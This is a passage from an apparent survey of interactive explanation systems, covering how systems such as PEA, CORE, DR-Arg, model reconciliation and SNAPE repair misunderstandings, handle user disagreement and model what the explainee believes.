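A user may also understand the advice but be unconvinced by it, as in an example from Moore and Paris's 1993 paper. The planner is in verbose mode, so PEA recommends SETF, contrasts it with SETQ and defines "generalized variable", all in one turn. The user replies, "I don't see why I should replace SETQ with SETF."

The planner finds in its text plan that it has already tried to persuade the user by contrasting what the two constructs can do. Its only way to persuade someone to act is to motivate the action, but it has several ways to do that, and it now picks one that traces PEA's reasoning. PEA says that it is trying to make the program more maintainable, that a change achieves this if the new construct has a more general use than the old one, and that SETF has a more general use than SETQ.

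This is better than repeating the contrast because it supplies the premise that connects SETF's wider use with maintainability. The user can now see what she would have to accept to agree. If she doesn't accept the premise, PEA can't justify it further, because it defines a maintainability-enhancing change as one that makes a construct more general.

In a footnote to *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report on the research project behind PEA, Paris says that some readers and users may feel that this replacement does not improve maintainability. She thinks it critical that they can see the rationale, because it helps them understand why the system made the recommendation. This is a good argument for showing the reasoning, since a user who understands it can decide to ignore the advice. But PEA would keep recommending SETF to that user and to everyone else.

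The planner treats PEA's knowledge as complete and correct, so it looks for the cause of every failure in the user or the wording, never in the advice itself. It could not easily do otherwise, because its user model represents the user's knowledge and goals as a subset of the system's own. The model can omit something PEA's knowledge includes, but it cannot represent a user's belief that contradicts that knowledge. Moore and Paris acknowledge this and say they are setting such conflicts aside.

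The interface makes the problem worse. PEA could not interpret a typed sentence like "I don't see why I should replace SETQ with SETF", so users had to point at the recommendation with a mouse and choose "Why?" from a menu. A curious user and a user who thought the advice was bad would make the same choice, and the planner would try to persuade them both.

### Pausing, resuming and digressing

PEA's planner delivers a complete answer and then waits for a reaction. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, which teaches people about simple electrical circuits, lets the learner react much sooner. *Generating Interactive Explanations* (Cawsey, 1991) separates content planning, which decides what to explain, from dialogue planning, which manages the conversation, including interruptions.

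EDGE starts with an outline of the whole lesson and fills in the details as it goes. According to Moore and Paris, it pauses after every sentence so that the learner can respond by choosing from a menu. If she asks about a topic that comes later, EDGE can reply, "We'll be getting to that in a moment." If she insists, or if the topic isn't in the outline, it answers at once. It then returns to the lesson with a phrase such as "Anyway, I was talking about" and adjusts the rest to account for the interruption.

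EDGE's pauses should make a failure easier to locate, since a "Huh?" after one sentence is probably about that sentence, whereas PEA's user had to react to a whole paragraph. But EDGE is less able than PEA to repair the failure. Moore and Paris point out that EDGE does not represent the effect each part of the explanation should have on the learner. Its content plans are much like schemas, so if one fails, EDGE can only look for another way to reach the overall goal, such as describing how a device works.

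Each system suits its task. A tutor has a lesson to get through, whereas a conversation with PEA follows the user's questions. Moore and Paris regard the two techniques as complementary and suggest combining them.

A further difficulty is that some questions are not signs of failure. Susan Haller's Interactive Discourse Planner (IDP) deals with this, and in *Planning Text about Plans Interactively* she tested it on driving directions. In one demonstration, a user asks whether to take Maple or Sheridan to the Eastern Hills Mall, and IDP replies that she should take Maple. She asks why, and IDP answers that this avoids heavy traffic. She asks why again, and IDP answers that Maple has fewer businesses along it than Sheridan.

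IDP treats both questions as pertinent, because it can answer them by extending its own plan for getting her to adopt the route. When she then asks why there is heavy traffic now, IDP classes the question as a digression. It tells her that it is rush hour, and brings the conversation back with "as I was saying taking Maple is a plan for avoiding heavy traffic".

IDP can also use a pertinent question to determine which kind of extension the user wants. In another demonstration, the user responds to the recommendation by asking, "Why not go on Sheridan?" IDP replies that she could take Sheridan, but that Maple avoids heavy traffic. If she had asked only "Why?", IDP would not have had to mention Sheridan. Haller puts incoherent questions in a third category and treats them as evidence of a more serious misunderstanding that needs clarification and repair.

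These distinctions would have helped PEA's planner, which has no way to represent a digression. But IDP's classification assumes that the listener automatically believes whatever IDP tells her, which Haller calls a strong assumption. Someone who asks why there is heavy traffic now might doubt that there is any, but IDP would still tell her that it is rush hour and return to its recommendation. Haller thinks the assumption is reasonable for simple factual information, such as directions or travel advice, but not for tutoring, where students may have misconceptions.

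### What the planner depended on

The repairs in PEA's dialogue look natural partly because its designers had prepared for them. By 1993 they had written more than 150 operators by hand, after studying how people explain things. With these operators, the planner could answer ten types of question, such as "Why?", "How do you achieve this goal?", "What is the difference between these two concepts?" and "Huh?" The designers also set the weights for choosing between operators by hand, and these weights stayed the same throughout a conversation.

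Moore and Paris report that they used many of the same operators in expert systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping doctors treat patients in cardiac intensive care. They expected some fields to also need their own strategies.

Moore and Swartout (1990) argue in *Pointing* that a pointing interface avoids many of the hard problems of working out what a typed question refers to. The interface needs the text plan to connect the words under the pointer with the goal behind them. A user who could point at "generalized variable" would not need to say "Huh?"

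Pointing still limits users to questions that the designers expected, and a menu that covers everything soon becomes too long. Mittal and Moore (1995), in *Dynamic Generation of Follow up Question Menus*, worked on limiting the number of choices in a patient education system, where clicking on part of a text opens a menu of requests for more information. The 1993 planner also did not let users return to an earlier topic or introduce a new goal, for example by asking what PEA would recommend if they cared about efficiency.

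In 1993 Moore and Paris reported that the planner was being built into two tutoring systems still under development. Later research on tutoring and advice explored two capabilities the planner lacked. Moore and her colleagues looked for more ways earlier explanations could influence later ones, beyond helping the program avoid repetition. Moore's 1995 book on the planner also discusses how a program could monitor whether a complex explanation is succeeding while still presenting it, which brings the approach closer to EDGE.

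None of this established that the repairs work. In her 1995 review of the book, *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, Cawsey praises its ideas but notes that it doesn't discuss system evaluation. She adds that most of the field, herself included, shared this weakness, and calls for studies comparing systems that adapt to the user with systems that don't. She also questions the assumption that computers should explain things the way people do. The published dialogue about SETQ and SETF doesn't show whether the repair worked, because it ends after PEA gives its examples, before the user replies.

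## What should the explainer do when the explainee understands and disagrees?

Suppose PEA's user had replied that replacing SETQ with SETF would make her program no easier to maintain. The planner could have tried another way to persuade her, but it could not consider whether she was right. An explainer that only clarifies can treat its knowledge as settled. Once the explainee disagrees, either side may be wrong, and the explainer may have to revise that knowledge as well as its wording.

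Suppose a lender's software puts an applicant's debts at 45%, and she replies, "My debts are 20%." The software should first ask what she counted. Both figures could be correct if she left out her student loan, and then there would be nothing to argue about. If they still disagree, the software has to weigh her word against its own evidence, which may be good, such as last week's bank statements, or poor, such as a form she filled in three years ago.

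### Every statement is a proposal

*Collaborative Response Generation in Planning Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1998) describes CORE, a system that does this kind of weighing and advises students on university courses. Its designers wanted it to negotiate with a user who disagrees, but they found no strategies for this in Moore and Paris's planner.

CORE treats everything that either party says as a proposal about what both should believe. A student who says that Dr. Smith isn't teaching AI is proposing that she and CORE should both believe it. CORE compares the proposal with its own beliefs and accepts it, rejects it or stays undecided. If CORE rejects the proposal, it suggests a modification, which the student then evaluates. She may want to modify that too, so one cycle of proposing, evaluating and modifying can contain another.

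The design follows what people do. Chu-Carroll studied 3,377 turns of conversation in which people planned rail shipments, booked flights or chose a movie. They modified 128 of the 133 proposals they rejected and dropped the other five.

In one of these conversations, a travel agent suggested booking two travellers on American. The customer asked why, and the agent explained that on USAir they might not get the seats they wanted. The customer understood this, but doubted that the travellers cared about seats and pointed out that a manager had recommended the USAir flight. The agent gave way. Nothing was wrong with the explanation, but the customer had better reasons for choosing USAir.

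### Weighing an objection

CORE attaches a strength to each of its beliefs, from "very weak" to "warranted", which means certain. A piece of evidence has two parts: a belief, such as that a professor is on sabbatical, and a link from that belief to a conclusion, such as that professors on sabbatical don't teach. CORE rates the evidence only as highly as its weaker part. If $b$ is the belief and $c$ the conclusion,

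$$\text{strength of evidence} = \min\big(\text{strength}(b),\ \text{strength}(b \rightarrow c)\big).$$

The student's word also counts as evidence, weighted by how confidently she speaks and how much she is likely to know. The designers made CORE an authority on degree requirements, but assumed that it had less information about professors' sabbaticals and that students knew best what they liked.

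In one example, CORE suggests that Dr. Lewis may be teaching a course. The student replies that Lewis isn't, because he is going on sabbatical in 1998. CORE has weak evidence for the sabbatical, since Lewis has been at the university for six years, and strong evidence against it, since he doesn't have tenure. The student's direct statement counts as strong evidence, so the combined evidence weakly favors a sabbatical. CORE needs strong support to accept a claim, so it stays undecided.

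CORE then checks whether this doubt matters by evaluating the student's main claim, that Lewis isn't teaching the course, once with her uncertain evidence and once without it. If it would accept the claim both times, or reject it both times, it doesn't need to ask about the evidence. In this case, CORE would accept her claim if it believed the evidence about the sabbatical and would otherwise remain undecided, so the sabbatical is worth asking about. If several pieces of evidence were in doubt, CORE would ask about the smallest set that could settle the main claim.

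CORE can ask in four ways, all of which people used in the recorded conversations. A lender could use them too.

| Way of asking | A lender's reply to "My debts are 20%" | Times people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Present contrary evidence and invite an attack on it | "Don't you still have a car loan?" | 15 |
| Ask for reasons | "How did you get 20%?" | 7 |
| Do both | "How did you get 20%? Our file shows a car loan." | 1 |
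| Only express doubt | "Only 20%?" | 6 |

The only reason CORE doesn't believe that Dr. Lewis is taking a sabbatical is that it thinks he lacks tenure, so it presents that evidence to the student: "Isn't it true that Dr. Lewis hasn't been given tenure?" The student might answer that his tenure came through yesterday, which would correct CORE's belief. She might also say that he got special permission for an early sabbatical, which would mean he didn't need tenure to take one. If CORE accepts either answer, it will also accept that Lewis isn't teaching the course.

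A reviewer of the paper suggested another answer, "So what?", which CORE could not handle. A student who gave this answer would be showing that she didn't see what tenure had to do with sabbaticals. This is a failure of understanding in the middle of a disagreement, and it calls for the sort of repair that PEA's planner makes.

### Choosing what to dispute

CORE argues against a claim only when it has enough evidence to reject it. An earlier paper, *Response Generation in Collaborative Negotiation* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1995), gives an example. The system says that Dr. Smith is teaching AI next semester, and the student answers that he isn't, because he is going on sabbatical next year. The system is certain that Smith has postponed his sabbatical until 1997. It also strongly believes that he won't be visiting IBM next year, and IBM is perhaps the only place he would want to spend a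 sabbatical. It therefore rejects both the student's reason and her claim.

The system now has to choose between defending its statement about the AI course and disputing the student's reason for doubting it, which is her belief in the sabbatical. It gives priority to the sabbatical because she has just raised it and because correcting that belief removes her grounds for doubt. It first uses its model of the student to predict whether she would change her mind about the course if she stopped believing in the sabbatical. If she wouldn't, it considers presenting evidence about the course itself, and then doing both.

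The system also predicts whether she needs evidence. She sounded certain, so simply contradicting her is unlikely to work. The system predicts that either the postponement or the IBM visit would be enough to convince her. To choose between them, it ranks evidence first by its own confidence in it, then by whether it is new to her, then by how few steps the argument takes. The first two criteria come from research on persuasion, and the third from Grice's rule against saying more than necessary. The system is more confident about the postponement, so it tells her that Smith is not going on sabbatical next year and that he has postponed it until 1997. If she objects again, it evaluates the new objection in the same way.

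The system ignores any disagreement that doesn't affect the main claim. If it agreed with the student that Smith wasn't teaching AI, it wouldn't correct the student about Smith's sabbatical. This saves time when the aim is to plan a timetable, but it is a bad rule for explanations. An applicant may accept that the lender will refuse her but dispute that her debts are 45% of her income. Under this rule, the lender wouldn't discuss the figure because they agree about the refusal, and its explanation might stay false.

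### What the judges preferred

Chu-Carroll and Carberry tested CORE's choices with a questionnaire. It contained five dialogues, each with CORE's response and four alternatives made by changing CORE's rules, for example by making it list all its evidence. Ten students of computer science or linguistics rated every response from "terrible" (1) to "very good" (5), without knowing which was CORE's. CORE's average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 3.9, while those for the alternatives ranged from 2.43 to 2.95. The students also ranked the responses, and CORE's came first on average in one dialogue, second in three and third in one.

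The judges mostly agreed with CORE about which belief to dispute, but not about how much evidence to give. In one dialogue they preferred more evidence than CORE gave, and in two others they preferred less. The researchers could not find a consistent reason for these preferences.

Nobody in this test actually disagreed with CORE, because the judges only read descriptions of what the student had said and what CORE believed. Their ratings show that CORE's responses looked sensible, but not that they would have changed a student's mind. Chu-Carroll and Carberry also leave out disagreements that the two sides cannot resolve.

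### How people argue over explanations

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question sessions and supreme court transcripts. They labelled each part by its role, such as a why-question or a counterargument, and derived a protocol from the patterns they found.

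The protocol has seven states. Four make up the basic explanation: the explainee has asked a question, the explainer has presented an explanation, the explainee has affirmed it, and the explainer has acknowledged this. Either side can ask a question along the way, and the explainer can also start explaining without being asked.

The other three states form a loop for arguments. If the explainee disputes the explanation, she presents an argument, and the explainer can affirm it, present a counterargument or explain further. The conversation then returns to the explanation, and she can start another argument.

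The protocol lets an argument end with the explainer's counterargument, whether or not the explainee agrees. It also keeps no record of what either side has conceded, because the researchers could not observe such commitments in the transcripts. It specifies which moves are available at each point, but not how the explainer should choose between affirming an argument and countering it. CORE's method of weighing evidence could help the explainer choose.

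Madumal and colleagues chart how often people argued but do not give exact figures. They report that arguments occurred in every type of human conversation except the Reddit sessions, and hardly at all in conversations between people and chatbots. This is weak evidence that people are less willing to challenge a machine, because the chatbots may have said little worth disputing, and 145 of the 398 dialogues came from the supreme court, where people are supposed to argue.

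To test the protocol, the researchers had 14 people play a computer version of Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. An assistant predicted an opponent's next moves, partly from the opponent's eye movements, and explained the predictions in a chat window. The players didn't know that a person was writing the assistant's messages. When one player objected, "No. He is going to El Paso", the assistant agreed that the opponent was now looking there.

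The protocol fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. The other five didn't fit because people made moves in parallel, such as asking a question and starting an argument before they had an answer. Only the players could depart from the protocol, since the hidden person was following it, which made the test less demanding. The test also didn't measure whether the explanations helped the players understand.

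### Arguing in order to understand

An explainee may argue to learn how the explainer would answer, even if she doesn't expect to change its mind. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents DR-Arg, a framework designed for this purpose. DR-Arg extends model reconciliation, which explains an AI system's plans by correcting the user's understanding of the task. The framework is meant to help the explainee see the decision from the explainer's point of view, even if she still disagrees with it.

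DR-Arg represents each side's knowledge as a set of logical formulas. The explainer's set, $K_R$, contains what it knows about the task. The explainee's set, $K_E$, contains what she thinks the explainer knows, and it may be empty. An argument consists of a claim and a set of premises, $\Gamma$, that are consistent, prove the claim and include nothing unnecessary. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises cannot all be true together:

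$$\Gamma_1 \cup \Gamma_2 \models \bot.$$

The explainee can query a claim, and the explainer can support it with an argument. Either side can refute something the other has said, using the other's earlier statements as premises. A side with no such move left says that it understands.

The paper's example uses only letters, but its logic fits a loan. An applicant asks why the lender refused her, and it answers that her debts are 45% of her income and its limit is 40%. She objects that her father has guaranteed the loan, so the limit shouldn't apply. The lender says the guarantee has lapsed. She asks why, and it says her father has closed the account behind it. She replies that her debt payments come out of that account, and that payments as large as the lender claims couldn't come out of a closed account. The lender has no counterargument, so it says it understands. She says the same, and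 the dialogue ends.

The exchange revealed two differences that the first explanation did not, one about the guarantee and one about the account. The lender would not have found either by repeating the 45% figure.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends. Each side has a finite number of formulas, cannot repeat a move, and can always say that it understands when it has no other move. They also prove that every dialogue that ends is successful, which means that the explainee can derive the decision from what she now thinks the explainer knows. To get there, she adds the premises of the explainer's arguments to her set and removes as few of her old formulas, $M$, as she needs to keep it consistent:

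$$K_E' = (K_E \cup \Gamma) \setminus M.$$

The second proof assumes that the explainee adds the explainer's premises to her set regardless of how the argument ended. In the loan version, the applicant made the last objection and the lender couldn't answer it. The update still adds "the account is closed" to her set and removes the rule she used to refute it. This is reasonable if the set describes only what the lender believes, since she can understand that the lender thinks the account is closed and still know that it is open. But the lender's own set doesn't change, even though the lender has just heard good evidence that its file is wrong, and DR-Arg provides no way for the lender to correct the file.

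### Simulations and a disconnected robot

Vasileiou and colleagues first tested DR-Arg on pairs of programs with randomly generated formulas. They compared the dialogues with a method that gives the explainee a single explanation. As an approximate measure of her understanding, they used the similarity between the two sides' sets:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2\,|K_E \cap K_R|}{|K_E|+|K_R|} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2\,|B_E \cap B_R|}{|B_E|+|B_R|}.$$

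The first part compares the formulas themselves. The second compares $B_E$ and $B_R$, the simple facts that follow from each set.

The dialogue increased similarity more than the single explanation in 62 of 64 comparisons. In the largest test with the most conflict, the dialogue increased it by 67.6% and the single explanation by 37.8%. But that dialogue took 556 moves, and few people would have the patience for that. The measure also tends to favour long dialogues, because the explainee's set becomes more like the explainer's as she adds more of its premises.

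The researchers then asked 97 people to find out why a household robot, Roomie, had no internet connection. Of these, 49 read a single explanation, while 48 could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then took a four-question multiple-choice test. Those who read the single explanation averaged 0.30 correct answers, and those who could ask questions averaged 2.60. Average satisfaction was 2.94 out of 5 for the first group and 3.57 for the second.

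The difference in test scores is large, but the comparison is probably unfair. Each test question had four possible answers, so people who guessed at random would have got one right on average. The group with the single explanation did much worse than that, which suggests that the explanation lacked the relevant facts or led people to the wrong answers. In the other group, people who asked one question averaged 1.18, and those who asked more averaged 3.02. The study is decent evidence that people learn more when they can ask several questions. It provides little evidence about disagreement, because the researchers wrote the objections and the participants had no views of their own about the robot to defend.

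### Letting both sides change

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) instead describes exchanges in which both sides' views can shift. In such an exchange, the lender could come to doubt that the father's account was closed. This suits Miller's question better than DR-Arg does, because an explainee who rejects an explanation may be right.

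Argumentative exchanges use abstract argumentation, which represents how arguments relate to each other but not what each one contains. Vasileiou and colleagues, who include Toni, object that a practical system needs those contents to express an argument to a user and to construct replies. For example, the applicant's last objection used the lender's own figure for her debts as a premise. A system that treated the lender's argument as a single unit could not have found that premise.

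### Honest parties and a shared language

Chu-Carroll and Carberry assume that both sides are open and honest and want the best joint outcome. A student and a course adviser may come close to this, but a lender and an applicant have money at stake. The applicant may understate her debts, and she could easily deceive a lender that gave her word extra weight because she knows her own finances.

The lender may also give a reason that isn't its real one. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) imagines a man named Oliver whose application for sickness benefit fails. The stated reason is that he could do other kinds of work, but the caseworker actually suspects him of faking his symptoms because he lives in an area with repeated reports of welfare fraud. Oliver could prove that he can't do any other work and still not address the real reason for the decision.

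The formal models also require both sides to use the same logical language. CORE worked from descriptions of what the student meant and could neither read nor write ordinary English. DR-Arg's users chose from prepared questions, and Madumal and colleagues relied on a person to write the assistant's messages. Current language models can do much of the translation between ordinary English and the logical language, as Vasileiou and colleagues propose. But they could still create a false disagreement by translating "debts" the same way for both sides when the applicant and the lender count different things as debts.

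### Why attribution scores are not reasons

Even an honest explainer needs reasons it can state and defend, and a neural network doesn't supply these by itself. Developers often explain a network's output with attribution scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to it. A common method called SHAP divides a prediction into a baseline and a score for each input:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_{\text{debt}} + \phi_{\text{income}} + \dots$$

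If $\phi_{\text{debt}}$ is −0.2, the applicant's debts lowered her estimated chance of repayment by 20 percentage points relative to the baseline.

In Toulmin's terms, this gives the lender a datum but no warrant. The lender can tell the applicant that her debts are 45% of her income and that this counted against her. But as Berman points out, an attribution score doesn't show which property of a value made it count. The applicant will naturally assume that 45% was too high. But a neural network can respond irregularly to its inputs, and this one might give a better estimate to someone with debts of 50%. The obvious warrant, that people with more debt are less likely to repay, would then be a false description of how the network works.

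Berman illustrates the danger with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's income and approves the loan if the total is even. An applicant who earns €31,000 gets the loan because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank truthfully tells every applicant that it based the decision on their income, but someone it turns down will probably think that she earns too little. If she argues that she earns more than a neighbour who got a loan, and the bank's software replies with statistics about income and default, they will be arguing about a rule that the bank doesn't use.

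Other common methods don't solve the problem. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of 35%, but this is another fact about her case, not a general rule. Developers can train a simpler model to imitate the network and take rules from that model, but the network may not follow the same rules.

Berman's solution is to make the predictions with a simpler model. In a generalised linear model, each input has a fixed weight, so its effect always goes in the same direction. If the weight on debt is negative, the lender can truthfully say that the model treats more debt as a sign of greater risk. Berman tried out such explanations in a workshop with orthopaedic surgeons, using predictions about the results of spinal surgery. The surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly, but this doesn't show how well the explanations would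 hold up in an argument.

A true warrant may still need backing. If the applicant asks why debt should make her a greater risk, the only backing a model trained on past loans can provide is a correlation in those loans. Berman suggests that a system should make this clear. It can also offer a possible cause, as long as it adds that this may not be the real reason for the pattern.

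## What should the explainer learn about the explainee?

A user who asks PEA what a generalized variable is probably doesn't know the term. PEA's planner can define it immediately. A system could also remember that she asked, so that it doesn't use the term without explaining it when she brings another program the next day.

Moore and Paris were mainly interested in the immediate repair, which they thought could make up for an unreliable user model. But they also cited studies of human experts, who learn from such questions. An expert quickly assigns a client to a stereotype, such as "beginner", and switches to another if the client's reactions show that the first was wrong. Moore and Paris's planner also used stereotypes, but somebody had to choose one before the conversation began. For digital circuits, for example, the planner assumed that system developers knew the term "output terminal"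 and that naive users knew only "output".

Moore and Paris admitted that their planner updated its user model only from users' answers to its own questions, such as which qualities of a program they wanted to improve. The two "Huh?"s in the dialogue about SETQ and SETF would therefore have left the model unchanged. Moore and Paris suggested that a system could record a term as known if the user asked nothing after hearing its definition, but they thought empirical studies were needed to establish what a system should conclude from users' follow-up behavior. EDGE, Cawsey's tutor for electrical circuits, also revised its user model when a learner asked for clarification.

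### How much one "Huh?" reveals

Probability theory offers a way to make such revisions. Suppose a system is 80% sure that a user knows the term "generalized variable". Suppose also that users who know the term say "Huh?" to the explanation 10% of the time, and users who don't know it say "Huh?" 70% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the user says "Huh?", Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she knows the term:

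$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{Huh?}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.14} \approx 0.36.$$

After one "Huh?", the system's estimated probability that she knows the term has dropped from fairly high to below half, so defining the term is now a sensible next step.

The calculation assumes that nothing else in the explanation could have confused her. PEA's answer also contained an awkward definition about right-hand and left-hand sides. Suppose this definition confuses half of all users, whether or not they know the term, and that everyone it confuses says "Huh?" A user who knows the term now stays quiet only if neither problem arises, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she says "Huh?" 55% of the time. For a user who doesn't know the term, the figure is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, or 85%. The update becomes

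$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.55}{0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.44}{0.44 + 0.17} \approx 0.72.$$

The same "Huh?" now lowers the probability only from 80% to 72%. The awkward definition is a much more likely cause, with a probability of 0.5/0.61, or about 82%. PEA's planner would still have defined "generalized variable".

A specific question avoids this problem. If she asks "What is a generalized variable?", the awkward definition is irrelevant, because it wouldn't prompt that question. Suppose 1% of users who know the term would ask this, and 40% of those who don't. The probability that she knows it then falls to 0.008/(0.008 + 0.08), or about 9%.

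A user's silence is also evidence that she knows the term. With the numbers above, a user who says nothing has a 92% chance of knowing it, and this holds with or without the awkward definition. Her silence is weaker evidence if she may have given up and left.

### Finding out what the explainee believes

A user can understand every word of an explanation and still have a different picture of the situation, which a list of the terms she knows can't represent. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for systems that make plans. It objects that earlier systems justified a plan using their own model of the task, and calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. If the user has a different model, the plan may look wrong to her however well the system justifies it. The paper's method, model reconciliation, looks for the smallest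 correction to her model that makes the plan look right.

Let $M^R$ be the system's model of the task and $M^H$ the model that it thinks the user has. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of a plan $\pi$ according to a model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system has chosen a plan that is cheapest in $M^R$. An explanation $E$ is a set of changes to $M^H$, each of which brings it into line with $M^R$ on one point. The system looks for the smallest set that makes the plan cheapest for the user as well:

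$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}.$$

Suppose a navigation system tells a driver to take Maple to the mall, and she would have taken Sheridan. She thinks Sheridan takes 12 minutes and Maple 15. The system has three facts it thinks she lacks: heavy traffic adds 8 minutes to Sheridan, a closed lane adds another 2, and a detour adds 6 to Maple. It estimates that Sheridan takes 22 minutes and Maple 21. The smallest explanation is the traffic alone, which raises her estimate for Sheridan to 20 minutes and leaves Maple at 15. The closed lane alone would not be enough, and mentioning the detour would make Maple look worse.

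The driver hears about the traffic and says she would still rather take Sheridan. The system predicted that she would agree, so its estimate of her model must be wrong somewhere. She may already know about the closed lane, the detour, or both.

| What she already knew | Sheridan, with traffic | Maple | Would she accept Maple? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
| The closed lane | 22 minutes | 15 minutes | Yes |
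| The detour | 20 minutes | 21 minutes | No |
| Both | 22 minutes | 21 minutes | Yes |

Only one of the four possibilities fits her refusal, so the system can conclude that she knows about the detour but not the closed lane, and tell her about the lane. Her "no" was more useful than a "yes", which would have ruled out only one possibility.

It could also have mentioned both the traffic and the closed lane at the start. That explanation is longer, but it works in all four rows. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, explains that such methods are needed because the original work on model reconciliation assumed that the system knew the user's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes explanations that hold for every model the user might have. Its search-and-rescue example has sixteen possible models, as many as four separate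 yes-or-no doubts about the user would produce.

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) proposes another approach, in which the system learns to predict how each possible explanation would change what users expect, without explicitly modeling their beliefs. This may be easier to build, but a system that predicts only reactions has less information for working out why a particular user rejected an explanation.

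The driver might also have heard about the traffic and not believed it. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) allows for this by defining explanation in terms of how people revise their beliefs. In this account, $\alpha$ explains $\beta$ to someone if, after revising her beliefs by $\alpha$, she believes $\beta$ and her beliefs are still consistent.

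In one example, Mary explains a wet floor to her two housemates. She tells Bob that it rained in the night, because he knows about the hole in the roof but slept in a windowless room. She tells Tom about the hole, because he noticed the rain but has been away. Mary could be wrong about what each man already believes, or about how he will respond. If Bob replies "So what?", he may have forgotten about the hole. If he replies "No, it didn't", he doesn't accept that it rained, and reminding him about the hole won't help.

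An explainee may also refuse an explanation because the system was wrong about her goal. The driver might accept every figure and still prefer Sheridan because she wants to stop at a pharmacy there. The system compared the routes by time, and correcting her beliefs about the traffic would not change her mind. It should ask what she wants from the trip.

The explainee may also dislike the way the system explains things. Moore and Paris suggested, as a future improvement, that their planner could change the weights it uses to choose between strategies if the user's feedback showed that those weights were unsuitable. For example, it might give shorter answers to a user who kept interrupting long ones.

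### Choosing the next move

A model of the explainee is useful only if it changes what the explainer does next. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) describes a program that explains the board game Quarto and chooses each step based on a changing model of the explainee.

SNAPE divides the game into small facts, such as that the board consists of individual fields, and groups them into blocks. It estimates how well the listener understands each fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. A block is finished when every estimate in it is above 0.75. SNAPE also estimates the listener's attentiveness and her expertise, meaning her general knowledge of the subject. At each turn it can introduce a new fact or return to an old one by repeating it, adding a detail or giving an example.

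Robrecht and Kopp treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. SNAPE gets a penalty at every step for the facts the listener hasn't yet understood, and a reward of 100 for finishing the block. It therefore favours moves that will probably finish the block soon, which it finds by simulating many ways the conversation could continue.

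Harry, a simulated listener, has expertise and attentiveness of 0.3 each. When SNAPE introduces the simplest kind of fact, it estimates his understanding of it at 0.3. A repetition has a 27% chance of working, and would raise his understanding to about 0.55 if it did. An example would raise it to 0.72, but has only a 12% chance of working, because Robrecht and Kopp assume that examples demand more attention. Both chances would be higher for a more attentive listener.

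SNAPE raises its estimate for that fact to 0.9 if the listener reacts positively and returns it to its starting value if she reacts negatively. After each block, SNAPE also revises its estimates of her expertise and attentiveness. These revisions change the likely results of every move, so SNAPE then has a new decision problem to solve.

Robrecht and Kopp tested this on simulated listeners. They started SNAPE with three assumptions about the listener and combined each with three patterns of feedback. The same feedback led to roughly the same final estimate of expertise, whatever the starting assumption. Most of the correction happened after the first three blocks.

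*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) extended the program to estimate how much mental effort the listener is making and how willing she is to speak up, and to compare Quarto with other games, such as chess. A full explanation took an average of 135 rounds for a simulated expert who gave mostly positive feedback, and 482 for a simulated learner who struggled.

Another simulated listener changed her behavior every 30 steps. The program's estimate of her expertise fell quickly when she began to struggle while giving plenty of feedback, but rose slowly when she improved while giving little. A person who rarely reacts could therefore keep getting explanations that don't suit their level of expertise for a long time.

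The simulations show that the program adapts as its designers intended, but not that adapting helps people. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), by the same group, tested this with 199 people. One third got a fixed explanation and could not react to it. Another third could react, but the program updated only its estimates of which facts they had understood. The last third could also react, and the program updated its whole model of the listener. Everyone then took a test on Quarto, which included choosing moves in the game.

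Only the people with the fully adaptive version did significantly better than those with the fixed explanation. The paper concludes that the broader model of the listener makes explanations more effective and efficient, but this goes beyond the data, because the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly in understanding or length. Both took nearly twice as many turns as the fixed explanation, so the extra material may account for some of the benefit. Participants also found the fixed explanation more consistent. The adaptive program sometimes put off answering a question because it estimated that the participant lacked the background to understand the answer.

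*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites research in which adaptive explanations did not consistently improve understanding more than non-adaptive ones.

### Language models that model the user

SNAPE needs a hand-built map of its subject, but a language model can discuss almost anything. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed using this ability to help people understand language models themselves. In what they call agentic interpretability, a person questions a language model over many turns, and the model infers what she understands so that it can teach her how it works. They compare the model to a teacher who judges success by what the student has learned.

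Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is less complete than inspecting a model's internals and less suitable when the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the person's reactions are part of the method and each person gets a different explanation.

COMPASS, a prototype presented at SEAMS (2026), a conference on self-adaptive software, models the user's attention and comprehension as hidden states. It estimates these states from the user's interactions and uses the estimates to adapt a language model's explanations. The paper reports that the approach is feasible in two case studies.

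A user who objects to an explanation could look at an explicit record of what the system believes about her, find "doesn't understand how debt is calculated", and correct it. If a language model forms the same impression without writing it down, she may notice only that its answers have become simpler.

### When the objection is right

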